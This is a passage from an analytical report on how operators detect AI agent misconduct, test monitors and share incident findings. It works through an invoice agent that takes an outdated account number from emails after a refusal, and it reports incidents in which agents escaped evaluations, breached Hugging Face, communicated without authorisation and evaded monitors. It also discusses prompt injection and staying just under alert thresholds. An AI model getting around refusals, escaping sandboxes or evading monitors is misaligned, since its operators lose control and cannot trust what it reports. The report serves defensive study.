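The office also has to test the new check on ordinary work. The company's twelve invoice agents produced about 750 normal runs in the last three months. Suppose the model reviewer flags 15 of them, or 2%, which is about one false alarm every four working days. In 12 of these runs, the supplier file was briefly unavailable, and the agent retried until it opened. The office tells the reviewer to ignore repeated requests for the same file, which leaves three false alarms, or 0.4%.

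That rate looks low partly because most runs never involve a refusal. If only 40 of the 750 runs do, the reviewer flagged 38% of them (15 runs) before the correction and still flags 8% after it. The office can use the overall rate to estimate how many alerts to expect. The rate among runs with a refusal measures how well the reviewer distinguishes an agent that handles an obstacle properly from one that goes around it, and it would matter more if refusals became common.

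The office fitted the exception to these 750 runs, so it needs later runs to measure the final rate. It also has to rerun the variants, because an exception can make the detector miss behaviour it should catch. For example, an agent that requests the locked file again between two mailbox searches should still trigger an alert.

### Deploying the check and searching old records

At first, the office can let the check record alerts without blocking anything. After a few weeks with few false alarms, it can let the rule block drafts and send the reviewer's alerts to a named member of staff, who has to decide what to do before the payment goes out.

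The office then applies the check to the past year's records, about 3,000 runs. Suppose it finds four earlier drafts with account numbers taken from emails. In three of them the number was still correct, so nobody complained, but the agent had broken the same rule. If all four came after a model update in March, the update is a likely cause.

Developers' searches have produced similar clues. OpenAI used its monitors to review millions of past runs. Over one training run that contributed to the main model in the Hugging Face incident, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about level, but more serious kinds, such as sharing data, rose sharply. A detector that counted only how often unauthorised communication occurred would have shown little change. Agents also probed systems outside the task more often, and some of this probing had earned the model rewards.

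A search can also turn up near misses. Anthropic reviewed recent internal evaluations for sandbox escapes and faulty sandbox settings. In the evaluations that used its own sandbox tools, it found no case of a model breaking out to reach outside systems. It also found various faulty settings that models had used, though none had led to a break-in, and began fixing them.

None of this works if the records have been deleted. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* states that Anthropic is moving towards keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models. Staff found the oldest of Anthropic's four incidents about seven months after it happened, in evaluation records that the company had kept for longer than that period. With 30-day retention, the records of a customer's incident that old would no longer be available.

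### Why hindsight flatters a detector

A detector built after an incident should catch that incident, because its builders know what the agent did and can keep adjusting the detector until the replay succeeds. Suppose each version of a reviewer instruction has only a 20% chance of catching an incident of this kind. If the accounts office tries 20 independent versions on its one record, there is a 99% chance that at least one will succeed. That version may still catch only a fifth of future incidents, a problem statisticians call overfitting.

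The same doubt applies to the live classifier that Anthropic built after its incidents. Anthropic reports that the classifier catches these behaviours "reliably" but gives no rate. The older monitors are a better guide to how a detector performs on unfamiliar behaviour, and their results were much more mixed. Auto mode mostly failed on the research model, and the after-the-fact monitor missed Mythos 5.

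OpenAI's tuning was reasonable, since a company that has just had an incident should make sure it can detect a repeat. But OpenAI acknowledges that "future incidents may not resemble this one", and its replay result gives little information about incidents that differ from it.

### What a fair test needs

For a fair test, the builders should fix the detector and its threshold before they see the incidents. Another operator's incidents are best, because an operator's own incidents tend to involve the same tools and prompts, and its staff have usually heard what happened. The accounts office could ask a company with similar agents to run the detector on that company's incidents and report which ones it caught.

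Developers can already use the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, which Anthropic published so that others can build on its analysis. If OpenAI replayed the transcript through the monitor it tuned on the Hugging Face incident, the result would be more informative than the original replay, as long as nobody had adjusted the monitor to the transcript first. The transcript will become less useful as a test as more developers study it.

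Outsiders can also deliberately look for what a detector misses. In February and March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. Anthropic has since fixed some of them.

A handful of incidents is too few to measure recall well. A detector that catches three unseen incidents out of three could still have a true recall as low as 37%. To show with the same confidence that recall is at least 90%, it would have to catch 29 out of 29 unrelated incidents. The four Opus 4.7 runs that attacked the same company would count as little more than one.

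The test also needs a false positive rate, because a detector that flags every run would pass every replay. That rate has to be measured on work similar to the work in the incident. Auto mode's 0.4% rate of wrongly blocked actions comes from ordinary requests by Anthropic's employees, so it can't be compared with the 66% it would have denied in the Mythos 5 incident. The right comparison would be the share of actions it denies in hacking exercises where the model stays within its limits.

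## What operators can share, and through which channels

Suppose the accounts office wants to warn other companies that an invoice agent may use an outdated account number when it can't open the supplier file. It could send them a short description, a detection rule or the complete record of the run. The most useful findings generally also reveal the most about the sender.

### Five kinds of finding

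The table lists the office's options from the least sensitive to the most.

| Finding | The accounts office's version | Usefulness for building a detector | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written account | "After a refusal, the agent took the account number from an old email" | Moderate | Low, if it leaves out names |
| Indicators | The outdated account number | Low, but a recipient can use them at once | Low to moderate |
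| Detection rule | An alert for a payment draft that follows a refused request for the supplier file | High, if the recipient has similar tools | Moderate |
| Baseline | The usual number of drafts each morning and each supplier's share of the payments | Low, unless the recipient runs a very similar agent | High |
| Annotated record | The whole run, with the mailbox search marked as the first bad step | Highest | Highest |

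A written account of an incident lets the recipient write a check for its own agents, whatever software it uses. But the recipient has to guess at anything the account leaves out, such as whether the agent retried a file before it searched a mailbox.

Indicators are the quickest to use, because a security team can search a year of logs for an account number in minutes. Matching indicators helped OpenAI and Hugging Face recognise that they were investigating the same incident. But the outdated number belongs to one paper supplier, so it would match nothing at a company that buys paper elsewhere. Indicators work best when one intruder attacks many companies, and less well when an agent oversteps its limits by itself.

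An operator that receives a detection rule can run it on its old records the same day, but the rule may conflict with the operator's own procedures. For example, a small company without a supplier file might allow its agent to take account numbers from emails, and a rule against doing so would flag every payment.

Baselines transfer worst. If the sender's agent drafts an average of 28 payments a morning with a standard deviation of 4, a recipient's agent that normally drafts 60 would be eight standard deviations above that average every day. A recipient can still use the baseline for a new agent that does nearly the same work, until that agent has its own history. A competitor can also learn from a baseline how many invoices the sender handles and how much it depends on its largest supplier.

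With an annotated record, the recipient can replay the incident, create variants and add the run to its training data. But the recipient's agent may use a different model and tools, so a detector trained on the record could learn to recognise the sender's software instead of the misconduct.

### What an incident report should contain

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposed a framework for deciding what investigators need to know. It borrows from aviation, where investigators trace an accident through a chain of causes, from the airline's procedures down to an individual's mistake. The framework sorts the causes of agent incidents into three groups, and the table applies them to the invoice agent.

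| Cause | What it includes | In the invoice incident |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, standing instructions, the software around the model | The instructions don't tell the agent what to do when a file is locked |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the available information | The refusal gave no reason, and the mailbox still held old account details |
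| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly | The agent assumed that the old number was still valid |

The causes can all apply at once, and each may need a different fix. The office could rewrite the instructions, make the accounting system display the reason for each refusal, or check every account number before payment. Ezell and colleagues use the term "cognitive errors" for visible flaws in an agent's behaviour, without assuming that it thinks like a person.

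Investigators need activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools to identify an incident's causes. Some of this is too sensitive to circulate, so the framework separates what operators should include in the report from what they should keep in case investigators ask for it.

| Information | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that reveal nothing about users | Every input and output of the model and the surrounding software, with times and anonymised user and session identifiers |
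| System documentation | The exact model and system version, links to public documents, harmless settings | Records of changes, training details and, for serious incidents, access to the same version of the model |
| Tools | Each tool's name, version, functions and access requirements | What the agent asked the tool to do, what came back, any errors, and the state of the tool before and after |

The state of the tool matters in the invoice incident because the reason for the refusal is recorded only in the accounting system's log. Without that log, another company might conclude that the software was faulty and add a check for crashes.

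Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a flaw in the office software assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, to show why missing information matters. Researchers showed that hidden instructions in an email could make the assistant reveal private data. The public notices describe the attack, but not whether the model mistook the hidden commands for the user's request or recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. The model's written reasoning might have shown which happened. A detector that looks for models explaining away suspicious instructions would be useful only in the second case.

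The framework also depends on records that many operators don't keep. Some AI companies offer approved customers "zero data retention", which normally means the company stores no prompts or outputs. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer when an agent makes purchases or financial decisions, even if nothing has gone wrong.

### A proposed format for exchanging findings

Sharif's AEBA draft would let one company's software read another's findings automatically. Sharif, its sole author, submitted the first version without the backing of any Internet Engineering Task Force working group. The second version, dated 26 August 2026, expires in February 2027.

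Every log entry in the format has a digital signature, which lets the recipient check who signed the entry and whether it has changed since. The signature covers the whole entry, so removing a supplier's name before sharing would invalidate it. Sharif's advice to store scrambled identifiers from the start partly avoids this. According to the draft, deleting personal data later, as privacy law may require, can break the chain that links each entry to the one before.

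The draft also has a structure for detection rules. In it, the accounts office's rule might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Identifier | com.example.refusal-then-payment |
| Description | The agent drafts a payment after the system refuses the supplier file |
| Scope | Agents that process invoices |
| Pattern | A refused request for the supplier file, a mailbox search and a payment draft, with no successful request for the file in between |
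| Severity | High |
| Action | Hold the draft until a person has checked it |

The recipient would still have to translate the rule. Sharif's draft standardises broad types of event, such as a tool call, but each company names its own tools, and the recipient's software may call the supplier file a "vendor master". The exchange format is also unfinished. The later section that the draft cites for its definition contains only a request for an official name for the file type.

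Operators share baselines as signed messages that identify the agent or group and give a validity period. Each baseline includes the rate of events, the mix of activities, the number of different tools, the cost of each task and the concentration of payments. The order of steps is optional. Without it, a recipient can't calculate the transition scores that expose an unusual sequence. An appendix meant to specify how companies should write baselines is still empty.

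If someone confirms that an agent is misbehaving, a central registry issues a revocation notice. The notice gives the agent's signing key, the reason, when it takes effect, and whether recipients should reject all the agent's events or only some. It automatically covers any agents the revoked agent created. Recipients may rely on a saved copy of the registry for up to 24 hours in critical systems and seven days elsewhere. The agents that breached Hugging Face gained administrator access in under 13 hours, so a notice could easily arrive too late. It also would not cover another agent that runs on the same model under a different key.

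### Where operators can send their findings

Operators can publish their findings, submit them to a shared database, exchange them within a closed group or report them to a government. The table includes MITRE, a non-profit that does security research for the US government, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023.

| Channel | Who reports | Who can read the report | How fast | Enough detail to build a detector? |
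|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's public report | Any company that chooses to | Anyone | From a day to many months | Sometimes |
| Public incident databases | Mostly volunteers, using news articles | Anyone | After the news coverage | Rarely |
| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Anyone | Trusted contributors, without names | No deadline | Possibly, for attacks |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Member companies | No public deadline | Outsiders can't tell |
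| Proposed sharing centres | Companies and government agencies | Probably participants | Undecided | Undecided |
| EU AI Act | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | Possibly, but other developers may never receive it |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services, which may inform other government bodies | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No |
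| Planned US federal process | AI developers | Federal officials | "Immediately" | Undecided |

#### Public reports and databases

How fast a company publishes can depend on whether it treats an incident as research or a security problem. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident in which its AI agents went rogue*, OpenAI said it had historically treated misaligned behaviour largely as a research question. It had described this behaviour in publications such as system cards, the documents that accompany new models. For the Hugging Face breach, it instead followed its security procedure and disclosed its involvement the day after responders made the connection.

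That first disclosure was enough to prompt Anthropic to search its own records, and Anthropic then urged other developers to do the same. Designing a detector takes more detail, some of which OpenAI supplied later in a full technical report, after an investigation with outside advisers including the security company CrowdStrike. Publishing in two stages helps other operators because they can start searching before the full explanation is ready.

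METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects cases from tests, company publications and confidential submissions. It notes that public materials often contain very little information about an incident. This makes the cases harder to interpret and to grade by severity.

Databases such as the AI Incident Database rely mainly on news coverage, so they contain even less. One entry in the incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, is *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025). It consists of a short AI-generated summary and an explanation of why the monitor classified the warning as an incident or hazard, with no logs because nothing had happened yet.

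Broad categories can also hide the detail that a detector needs. Ezell and colleagues describe two accidents involving the same self-driving car. In one, the car failed to deal with unexpected braking, and in the other it misread a stop sign. A database might record both as collisions with the same technical cause. Databases are better suited to tracking which industries and kinds of harm appear most often.

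#### Closed groups

MITRE's scheme, launched in 2024, is the existing channel closest to what the accounts office needs. MITRE says anyone can submit an incident, and a community of trusted contributors receives the anonymised data. The scheme's early partners included Intel, JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft and Verizon Business. According to SecurityWeek, organisations that submit an incident can then be considered for membership, which gives them a reason to contribute.

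MITRE (2024) built its incident record on STIX 2.1, a standard format for describing cyber threats. The record lists the affected system and its users, the attacker, and how the incident was detected. The format suits a hijacked agent better than the invoice agent, which had no attacker. The detection method is useful in both cases, because the recipient can use it to decide which log to examine. MITRE (2025) made faster sharing an aim of a follow-on project.

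Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in 2025 to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. These companies have the staff and records to use detailed findings. The exchange is confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether members send each other complete transcripts or only warnings. The accounts office isn't a member and would benefit only if the developer of its model improved safeguards as a result.

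Several proposals would create a broader exchange. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information sharing and analysis centre, modelled on the centres that banks and power companies use to warn each other about attacks. Hersman (2026) argued in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* for an "AI threat fusion center". Muncaster (2026) reported in August, in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, that the Open Secure AI Alliance planned a Shared AI Findings Exchange. The value of these exchanges for detection will depend on whether members contribute records or, as security teams have often done, only indicators.

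#### Reporting laws

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for a first report: two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. A draft of the code also asked for the chain of events and a root cause analysis. Ezell and colleagues pointed out that the EU had not explained how to do this analysis or what information to base it on.

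OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident. But the EU rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. A regulator could therefore hold a detailed report while another company's agents repeat the incident.

California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. The state's law, SB 53, covers incidents such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. A report only has to include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description in plain language and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The law exempts these reports from public records requests.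 From 2027, the state will publish yearly summaries that anonymise and combine the details. These could reveal trends but wouldn't help anyone write a detection check.

GovAI recommends extending such laws to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. That would have covered most of the incidents of 2026. But if companies had to report each of that year's tens of thousands of troubling episodes separately, the serious cases would be hard to find, so companies would have to group similar attempts.

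US federal rules on incident reporting are still taking shape. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice copy of the form failed to load. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the response. The White House's new AI task force announced that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put a defence official in charge of designing a process. Three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents. At the end of November, companies still decided what, when and how to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

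These duties fall on developers of advanced models, so none would require the accounts office to report its misdirected payment. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that independent reporting is also urgently needed for open models, which anyone can download, and for the agents people build with AI models. They cite a demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that open models running on local computers could power a worm that adapts as it spreads. A developer would not necessarily have any record of what that worm did.

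### Why operators withhold findings

#### Users' privacy

Removing private details from activity logs can also remove the evidence. If the accounts office blacks out every bank account number, the recipient can't see that the number in the draft differs from the one in the supplier file. The office could instead consistently replace the old number with "account A" and the new one with "account B". The mismatch would still be visible, although someone who knew the supplier might recognise it from the dates and amounts.

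Companies can also train a shared detector without exchanging their records. Developers can more easily share records from their own evaluations, because many of these involve few or no customers. This is probably one reason why the public evidence about agent incidents comes mostly from tests.

#### Legal exposure

A detailed report can help a regulator or an injured customer build a case. In October 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the FTC sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that the FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and that Anthropic warned the inquiry could bring significant costs.

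A subpoena can reach internal documents as well as shared reports, so keeping a report private gives a company limited protection. Its lawyers may still advise staff to write less down or investigate less widely, which leaves fewer findings to share. GovAI proposes testing "safe harbor" arrangements, in which authorities give companies some protection from penalties if they report early and candidly. Blanket immunity would let a negligent company escape responsibility by reporting first, but a narrower arrangement could protect the report while leaving the company liable for the harm.

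#### Competition

A company that publishes its incidents may look less safe than one that hides them. Of the 24 publicly reported incidents in METR's collection, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. These counts largely reflect how much each company publishes, but a reader could take them to mean that Anthropic's models misbehave most often. Reports can also reveal how a company trains its models or where its product is weak.

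Developers would risk less by being candid if all of them had to report. An intermediary can also remove the company's name. METR's collection includes two incidents that companies shared anonymously during a pilot assessment in early 2026. But according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, only four companies took part: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Anyone guessing the source of either incident would therefore have at least a one in four chance of being right, and technical details could improve the odds.

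#### Informing attackers

Anyone who knows that an alert starts at $5,000 can request $4,900 to avoid it. Sharif's draft therefore forbids operators from disclosing thresholds to outsiders and allows them to exchange rules only with parties they trust. It also recommends adding some randomness to sampling and thresholds, so that an agent or attacker can't find a safe limit by trial and error.

An operator can usually describe the misconduct without revealing the threshold or the method of attack. The accounts office risks little by warning that agents may look elsewhere after a refusal, since the warning doesn't help anyone steal money. Describing a software flaw is riskier, and the operator normally has to wait until the supplier has fixed it.

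### What a public version can leave out

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in redacted form, includes a long appendix on how the company monitors its internal agents, with sections on tests of the monitors and their limitations. Other operators could reasonably use it as a guide.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the internal version of the report for METR. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to the safeguards or the models' training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

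An operator that copied the monitoring from the public version might therefore trust it too much. The review warns of the weakness, but without the withheld examples, a reader can't build a check for whatever the monitors missed. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and made no redactions, but the reviewers' freedom to publish their conclusion didn't make the evidence public. The review was also fairly light, and the reviewers worked only from the internal report, so they couldn't test the monitors themselves.

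A second review in November had different terms. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains that METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material, so readers could at least learn when important evidence was missing.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that this isn't enough, because nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. Developers have no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, so Cotra thinks it is too early to talk of outsiders "verifying" their claims. Detectors have the same problem. If METR and Anthropic disagree about how well a monitor works, other operators need to see the missed cases to judge who is right.

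Some evaluators now work inside the companies. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessment team has, according to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Apollo Research has announced a pilot with OpenAI. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that such evaluators check, among other things, whether monitors cover every internal use of agents, whether they would detect an agent operating outside its developer's control, and whether they can be trusted.

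An evaluator with access to several developers could also replay one company's incidents through another company's monitor. Neither company would have to see the other's records, but both would have to agree to this use.

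## How much sharing improves detection

An operator that shares its findings hopes to hear about other operators' failures before its own agent repeats them. Its chance of being warned in time depends on how many operators take part and how many of their findings never reach it.

### A model of pooled sightings

Suppose each company's invoice agent pays an outdated account about once every five years on average. A company that learns only from its own experience waits an average of five years to see its first failure. If 20 companies face the risk independently, they have about four failures a year between them, or one every three months.

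A failure elsewhere helps the accounts office only if somebody notices it and reports it, and if the office reads the report and has an agent that could fail in the same way. The rate of useful warnings from the other companies is therefore

W = (N − 1) × λ × n × r × u × a

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Companies in the group | 20 |
| λ | Failures per company per year | 0.2 |
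| n | Share of failures that the company notices | 50% |
| r | Share of noticed failures that it reports | 30% |
| u | Share of reports that the recipient reads and acts on | 60% |
| a | Share of reports that apply to the recipient's agent | 50% |

If every failure elsewhere led to a useful warning, W would be 3.8 warnings a year. With these values, only 4.5% do, so W is 0.17, or about one warning every six years.

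The chance that a warning arrives before the office's own first failure is W/(W + λ), which is 95% without losses and 46% with them. Because the failure rate cancels out, sharing helps as much with rare failures as with common ones if warnings arrive instantly. Doubling the share of failures that companies report, from 30% to 60%, raises the chance from 46% to 63%. Doubling the number of other companies has the same effect, but the group's size makes no difference if none of them notices its failures.

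The model also assumes that companies run into the failure at unrelated times. Twenty companies whose agents run on the same AI model may all run into it in the week after an update, too soon for a warning from one to help the others.

### What threat-intelligence feeds show

Computer security offers a way to test the model. Security teams exchange or buy threat-intelligence feeds, which list indicators such as attackers' network addresses and the fingerprints of malicious files. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) compared 47 feeds of addresses and eight of file fingerprints over almost eight months. Of the addresses listed for scanning networks, 73% appeared in only one feed. The figure was 88% for password guessing and over 97% for the other kinds of attack.

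When feeds overlap little, each extra feed adds indicators that the others lack, but each may still cover only a small share of the threats. Li and colleagues measured the coverage of nine scanning feeds with a "network telescope", a block of 16 million mostly unused addresses that receives traffic from computers scanning the internet indiscriminately. In three months it recorded 20.7 million scanning addresses. The nine feeds together contained less than 2% of them, and most feeds typically listed an address one to three days after the telescope first recorded it.

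Expensive feeds also overlapped little. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) studied two leading vendors in a market where prices run from about $100,000 to $650,000 a year. For 22 attacker groups that both vendors tracked, on average only 2.5% to 4.0% of the indicators appeared in both feeds.

That overlap gives a rough estimate of the share of a group's indicators that each vendor found. If each independently finds a share c, then a fraction c/(2 − c) of their combined list will appear on both vendors' lists. An overlap of 2.5% to 4.0% therefore implies that each found about 5% to 8% of the indicators. The true share could be higher if the vendors watch different customers, since their lists would then overlap less than chance predicts.

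When both vendors listed an indicator, the second added it more than a month after the first, on average, although there were only 44 such cases. A delay D multiplies the chance of a timely warning by e^(−λD), where λ is the failure rate. For a failure that happens once in five years, a month's delay reduces that chance by less than 2%. If a new model version makes every invoice agent fail about once a month, the same delay reduces it by 63%.

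*Sharing cyber threat intelligence* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2024) analysed about six million entries from ten public sources, all in STIX, the format on which MITRE built its AI incident record. Only 4.1% of the data appeared in more than one source. The sources shared 72% of web addresses no later than the day they appeared on VirusTotal, a service that checks files and addresses with many antivirus products, but shared malware signatures much later. Only 0.09% of the indicators included a rule that software could use to detect an attack, so a format that can carry detection rules does not ensure that anyone supplies them.

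*TIBlender* (2026) describes a system that collects indicators from social media. Six public feeds each lacked between 83.0% and 99.6% of the indicators the system found. The system and the feeds had 1,126 indicators in common, and the system found 18.7% of these first.

Other evidence suggests that sightings are not independent, as the model assumes them to be. *The Age of DDoScovery* (2024) compared records of attacks that flood a website with traffic. Data from the security company Netscout confirmed 2% to 6% of the targets seen by each of four academic observatories, but 20% of the targets seen by all four. If sightings were independent, these figures would be about the same. Some attacks are evidently easier for everyone to see, and pooling exposes fewer of the inconspicuous ones than the model predicts. With agents, five companies might report an obvious loop of retries to the group,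 while none report a single wrong account number.

Coverage looks much better when researchers count whole attacks instead of individual indicators. In *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (Emeksiz, Khatiwala and colleagues, 2026), two types of public source together had information on 92.6% of 54 attacks on power companies, hospitals and similar targets. A source didn't need to list the exact address used, because the researchers also accepted a match on, for example, the attacker or the malware family. The 92.6% doesn't measure how often a defender would have had a warning, because the study included only attacks with at least one public signal by the day of the attack and also counted information published afterwards.

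An intruder can change an address in minutes, so an exact indicator soon goes out of date. A model's tendency to look for a way round a refusal may persist across many companies until the developer changes the model. A description of that behaviour could stay useful for longer than most entries in a feed, but nobody has measured this for agents.

Proposals for sharing in this area have so far concentrated on attacks by outsiders. *BinaryShield* (2025) proposes that separate services exchange fingerprints of prompts that contain planted instructions, without revealing the prompts. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues that no single deployment sees enough attacks to characterise new ones quickly. It describes a signed public feed of attack patterns and says its own is the only known example for language models. Neither proposal would alert the accounts office to an agent that breaks a rule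 when no attacker is involved.

### Training a joint detector without exchanging records

In federated learning, operators train one detector together while each keeps its own records. A server sends every operator the same starting model. Each operator trains it on its own runs and returns the changed parameters, and the server averages them and sends out the result for another round. The standard average gives each operator a weight in proportion to its amount of data:

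θ_new = Σ (n_k/n) × θ_k

Here θ_k is the set of parameters from operator k, n_k is its number of runs and n is the total number of runs. Suppose one parameter measures how suspicious it is to search a mailbox after a refusal. An operator with 1,000 runs gets 0.8 and one with 3,000 runs gets 0.4. The new value is (1,000 × 0.8 + 3,000 × 0.4)/4,000 = 0.5. The operator with fewer runs may have had good reason for its higher value, for instance if it was the only one with an incident.

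The updates can still leak information, as *DP-FlogTinyLLM* (2026) notes. The paper applies federated learning to system logs and says that few studies have used it to find anomalies in them. Adding random noise to the updates can limit what they reveal about any one record, but it usually reduces accuracy.

Results from intrusion detection depend on how much the participants' data differs. In *EdgeDetect* (2026), accuracy fell from 98.0% when participants had similar data to 94.2% when their data differed strongly. *FedLiTeCAN* (2025) describes a detector for attacks on cars' internal networks. Federated training reduced its performance by about 6.5% with four participants and 9.6% with six, but the extra participants came from dividing one dataset further, so some also had less data.

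*Mist-Assisted Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection in Heterogeneous IoT Networks* (2025) reports a smaller problem with household and industrial devices. With 100 participants whose data differed, the detector still scored above 0.82 on the ranking measure used for Zavrak's detectors, though its accuracy varied more with over 50 to 70 participants. The worst result comes from a related task, malware classification, in *Federated Learning for Malware Image Classification under Data Heterogeneity* (2026). When participants' data differed most, accuracy was less than half of what it was when their data was similar.

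*Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests the method on agents' records. The researchers built FGLGuard, a detector for groups of agents that send each other messages, and divided runs from existing safety tests among four simulated operators. The table gives scores on the ranking measure for three collections of runs.

| How the detector was trained | Agent-SafetyBench | R-Judge | AgentDojo |
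|---|---|---|---|
| On unrelated data (G-Safeguard) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| By each operator alone | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| On everyone's pooled records (G-Safeguard) | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| By federated learning (FGLGuard) | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.68 |

Training with the other operators raised the score by 0.06 to 0.13 compared with training alone. Yu and colleagues also stress that federated learning outperformed training on pooled records, but the two detectors had different designs, so the federated detector's other improvements may explain the result.

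In a live test on AgentDojo, attackers who planted instructions achieved their aim in 40% of attempts when there was no detector, 32% on average with detectors that operators had each trained alone, and 23% with FGLGuard. The detection threshold allowed up to 10% of harmless runs to trigger an alert, which is more false alarms than most operators could handle.

The advantage shrank when the operators' records differed. In the most extreme case, where half the operators had no unsafe runs, FGLGuard's score on Agent-SafetyBench dropped to 0.58, compared with 0.52 for ordinary averaging and 0.51 for training alone. Training on pooled records still reached about 0.7. Exchanging updates therefore preserved only part of the benefit of pooling records when operators had the most to learn from each other.

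FGLGuard does better than ordinary averaging here because it penalises an operator's model for moving far from the shared one. The penalty is (μ/2) × ‖θ − θ_shared‖², where μ sets its strength. Without the penalty, an operator with only harmless runs would tend to train its copy to classify everything as harmless.

In another test, each of the four operators had a different kind of run, and one operator's runs were artificial examples of planted instructions. The joint detector scored within 0.03 of a detector trained on pooled records from all four. A detector trained only on another operator's kind of run scored about 0.54 to 0.57 on average, little better than guessing. This suggests that the accounts office should contribute its own runs to a joint detector instead of copying a finished one from a company whose agents write code.

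A language model labelled Agent-SafetyBench, and its labels agreed modestly with those of a second model, GPT-5 (0.38 to 0.43, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The trial also left out much of what makes sharing difficult, such as incompatible logs, legal obstacles and participants that drop out. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial using the private records of separate companies.

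### July 2026 as evidence for sharing

The searches that followed OpenAI's disclosure are the best-known example of one company's incident helping another find its own. Within three days, Anthropic found three break-ins its monitoring had missed, the earliest from April.

The quick results show the value of searching more clearly than the value of what OpenAI disclosed. Anthropic did not need to know how OpenAI's agents had escaped to find runs in which a supposedly sealed evaluation had reached the internet, and it could have run the same search in May. If it had searched at the end of every month, it would have found the April incident within weeks instead of months, provided that the search could detect it.

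Another company's incident can persuade a company that searching for break-ins is worth the effort. Suppose a search costs $100,000 and finding an unnoticed break-in saves $1 million. If managers believe there is a 2% chance of finding one, the expected saving is $20,000 and they will not search. If a competitor's disclosure raises their estimate to 30%, the expected saving rises to $300,000 and a search is worthwhile, even if the disclosure contains no technical detail.

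OpenAI's disclosure also suggested where to look. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 cybersecurity runs and found three of the four incidents that the company now knows about. Its later search covered 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many. The disclosure may not be the only reason the first search found so much, because evaluations that tell a model to hack, without the usual safeguards, are an obvious place to start.

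In other cases, companies needed information from others. OpenAI and Hugging Face had to compare traces to confirm that they were investigating the same incident, and OpenAI needed Transluce's findings to know which activity on government websites to look for. A general instruction to search more carefully might not have been enough in either case.

The July episode also has no comparison group, so nobody knows what Anthropic, Google and Meta would have found that summer without the disclosure. Press coverage and questions from customers may also have pushed them to search. Several of the incidents involved the same testing vendor, so a warning about one was unusually likely to apply to the others. Twenty accounts offices with different software could expect less benefit from sharing.

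A trial could separate the effect of sharing an incident from the effect of prompting a search. An industry group could ask all its members to search their records for incidents in which an agent exceeded its permissions, and give half of them a detailed account of a recent case. If that half found more incidents for the same amount of work, the account itself would have helped. If both halves found equally many, effort would be better spent on regular searches than on sharing accounts.

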